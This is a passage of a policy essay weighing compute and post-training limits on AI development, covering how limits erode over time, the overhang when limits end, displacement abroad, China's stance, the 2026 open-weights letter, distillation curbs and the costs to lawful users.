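| Half | $3 \times 10^{23}$ | $6 \times 10^{23}$ |
| One-tenth | $1.2 \times 10^{23}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{23}$ |

A research limit can be useful without stopping everyone. One that only halved the speed of research progress would keep a compute limit effective for twice as long. However, cutting the number of researchers by 90% might cut progress by less than 90%, because those who remain could focus on the most promising ideas and have AI agents do much of the work.

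Governments could also lower the limit as methods improve, and Scher and colleagues expect negotiators to adjust the thresholds. But a lower limit would be harder to enforce. To have the same effect after two years at the threefold rate, the limit would have to fall to about $1.1 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in eight days. At the sixfold rate, it would have to fall to about $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, which the same chips can perform in two days.

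California's law may already be eroding in this way. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than the law's threshold of $10^{26}$ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and many used far less.

### When a limit ends

A limit on what companies may train doesn't stop them from inventing better methods. Larsen and colleagues call the resulting stockpile of unused methods an overhang. If governments lifted the limit, or a company broke it, AI could improve very quickly as companies started using them. Someone could also leak or steal the methods while the limit is in force.

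Ivanov's figures give a rough idea of the size of this problem. Over two years without a limit, the best open-weight models would gain about 26.6 points on the index. With a perplexity limit they would gain 13.8, leaving them 12.8 points behind when the limit ended. If companies caught up completely over the next six months, the models would gain about 19.5 points in that time, nearly three times the usual speed.

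Larsen and colleagues think this trade is usually worth making. An overhang makes a delay harmful only if the faster progress afterwards does more damage than the extra time prevents, and governments might lift the limit gradually or never. A two-year delay could be well worth six hectic months afterwards if people used it for serious work on monitoring and security, but probably not if they only waited. Limits on research help because they keep the stockpile small, and Larsen and colleagues would be much more enthusiastic about OpenAI's proposal if it included such limits.

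### Would the work move abroad?

MIRI accepts that limits in only some countries would gain a limited amount of time. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the agreement elsewhere, the next closest developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Scher and colleagues therefore want nearly every country to join, with economic sanctions for those that refuse. They acknowledge that the agreement would also mean giving up useful AI abilities and America's lead. They accept these losses because they think the alternative is a substantial risk of human extinction.

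*The Open Weight Paradox*, by Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser in the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions can reduce oversight without reducing risk as much. When people lose access to a technology and have no good alternative, some use it secretly, some depend more on foreign cloud companies, and others turn to providers outside Western regulation. Gomes cites a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of whom knew or suspected that employees were using prohibited AI tools.

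That survey is good evidence that people ignore bans on chatbots, but an employee opening a website is very different from a company moving a large training run abroad. Chip smuggling is more relevant. The American case that Gomes describes involved enough money for about 5,000 H100s, which could fill hundreds of small clusters but only a twentieth of a 100,000-chip data center. So displacement is a strong objection to limits on small runs, but a weaker one to limits on the largest ones.

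Gomes would leave model weights open and regulate the hardware instead. Chips could record training runs and cap the compute available to unapproved work. Governments could also subsidize access to monitored clouds, so that people have less reason to go elsewhere. These measures would apply to every model, including those already published. But older chips lack these mechanisms, as Gomes acknowledges, and 16 of them are enough for a lot of post-training.

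### China

China's choices matter more than those of any other country except the United States, because Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models. Its official position favors openness. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls for international open-source communities and for sharing technology with developing countries. But its AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published that September, warns that open models can pass their flaws on to products built from them and help criminals train malicious models. Neither document proposes a ceiling on training or the foreign inspections that the MIRI draft requires.

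A limit on post-training would hurt China. Its companies have fewer chips than their American rivals, so they depend more on efficient methods, and publishing weights wins them users around the world. But China would also gain something from a treaty, since it would stop a race in which the United States has about five times as much computing power.

Some Chinese companies have shown restraint. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, and Moonshot left cyberattack material out of Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. These companies were addressing particular dangers, and their decisions are weak evidence of whether the Chinese government would accept a general limit.

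### The open-weights letter

In July 2026, many technology companies signed a letter defending open weights, after reports that US officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. According to Anthropic, the letter argues that open weights give more people access to AI, strengthen competition and give customers more control. It also claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access helps defenders more than attackers.

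Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company had never advocated one. He agrees with the letter about access and competition but doubts that openness always favors defenders. In biology, for example, an attacker with a capable model might quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years.

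Amodei also argues that a ban on American companies would miss the people most likely to misuse a model, who aren't legitimate American businesses. This is the clearest case of a limit that would fall almost entirely on lawful users. Anthropic instead wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, tighter controls on chips going to China, and a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation".

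Amodei calls chip controls the most efficient way to keep China from building stronger models than the United States. Gomes draws a different lesson from R1, which DeepSeek built despite export restrictions. Both could be right, since the controls may still delay stronger models even though they didn't prevent R1.

### Curbing distillation

Because distillation takes little compute, it lets Chinese companies partly make up for their shortage of chips. Amodei thinks it can bring them within a few months of the American frontier, but not past it.

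Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, because Claude is one of the models that rivals would want to copy. The argument is still fairly strong, because a closed model's developer can refuse customers, which gives it a way to enforce limits on distillation. The letter's signatories also accept that concerns about distillation need targeted legal and commercial measures, so this is one of the few points on which the two sides largely agree.

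A curb on copying closed models through their outputs would be hard to apply. The necessary text costs little, and requests for it can look like those of a busy commercial product. A company could also split its requests among many accounts. Once one developer has copied a closed model's abilities and published the weights, everyone else can use that model as a teacher, as Thinking Machines Lab did with Kimi K2.5. A curb could therefore delay the first open copy of a new ability but would do little to delay later ones. Based on Amodei's estimate of the gap, that delay might last some months for each generation of models.

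### The cost to lawful users

How much a rule burdens lawful users depends heavily on what it covers. Gomes points out that most countries can't train leading models, so adapting open-weight ones is one of their few ways to build AI for their own languages and institutions. A ban on open-weight models would seriously harm those countries.

A limit on large runs would hardly affect small fine-tuning projects at first. The two Cantonese models in *CantoneseLLM v2* took about 2,800 chip-hours in total, including failed attempts. Even on H100s running at the fast rate that Scher and colleagues assume, that would be about $10^{22}$ FLOP across several runs, a tenth of the MIRI draft's limit for a single run. The limit would affect a company like Cursor much more. Cursor wants to turn an open-weight model into one of the best coding agents in the world, which is the kind of work the limit is meant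 to slow.

This would change if governments kept lowering the limit to offset better methods. After two years at the sixfold rate, a limit of $2.8 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP might forbid the longest of the Cantonese runs, while the owner of an unmonitored cluster could still exceed it in a weekend.
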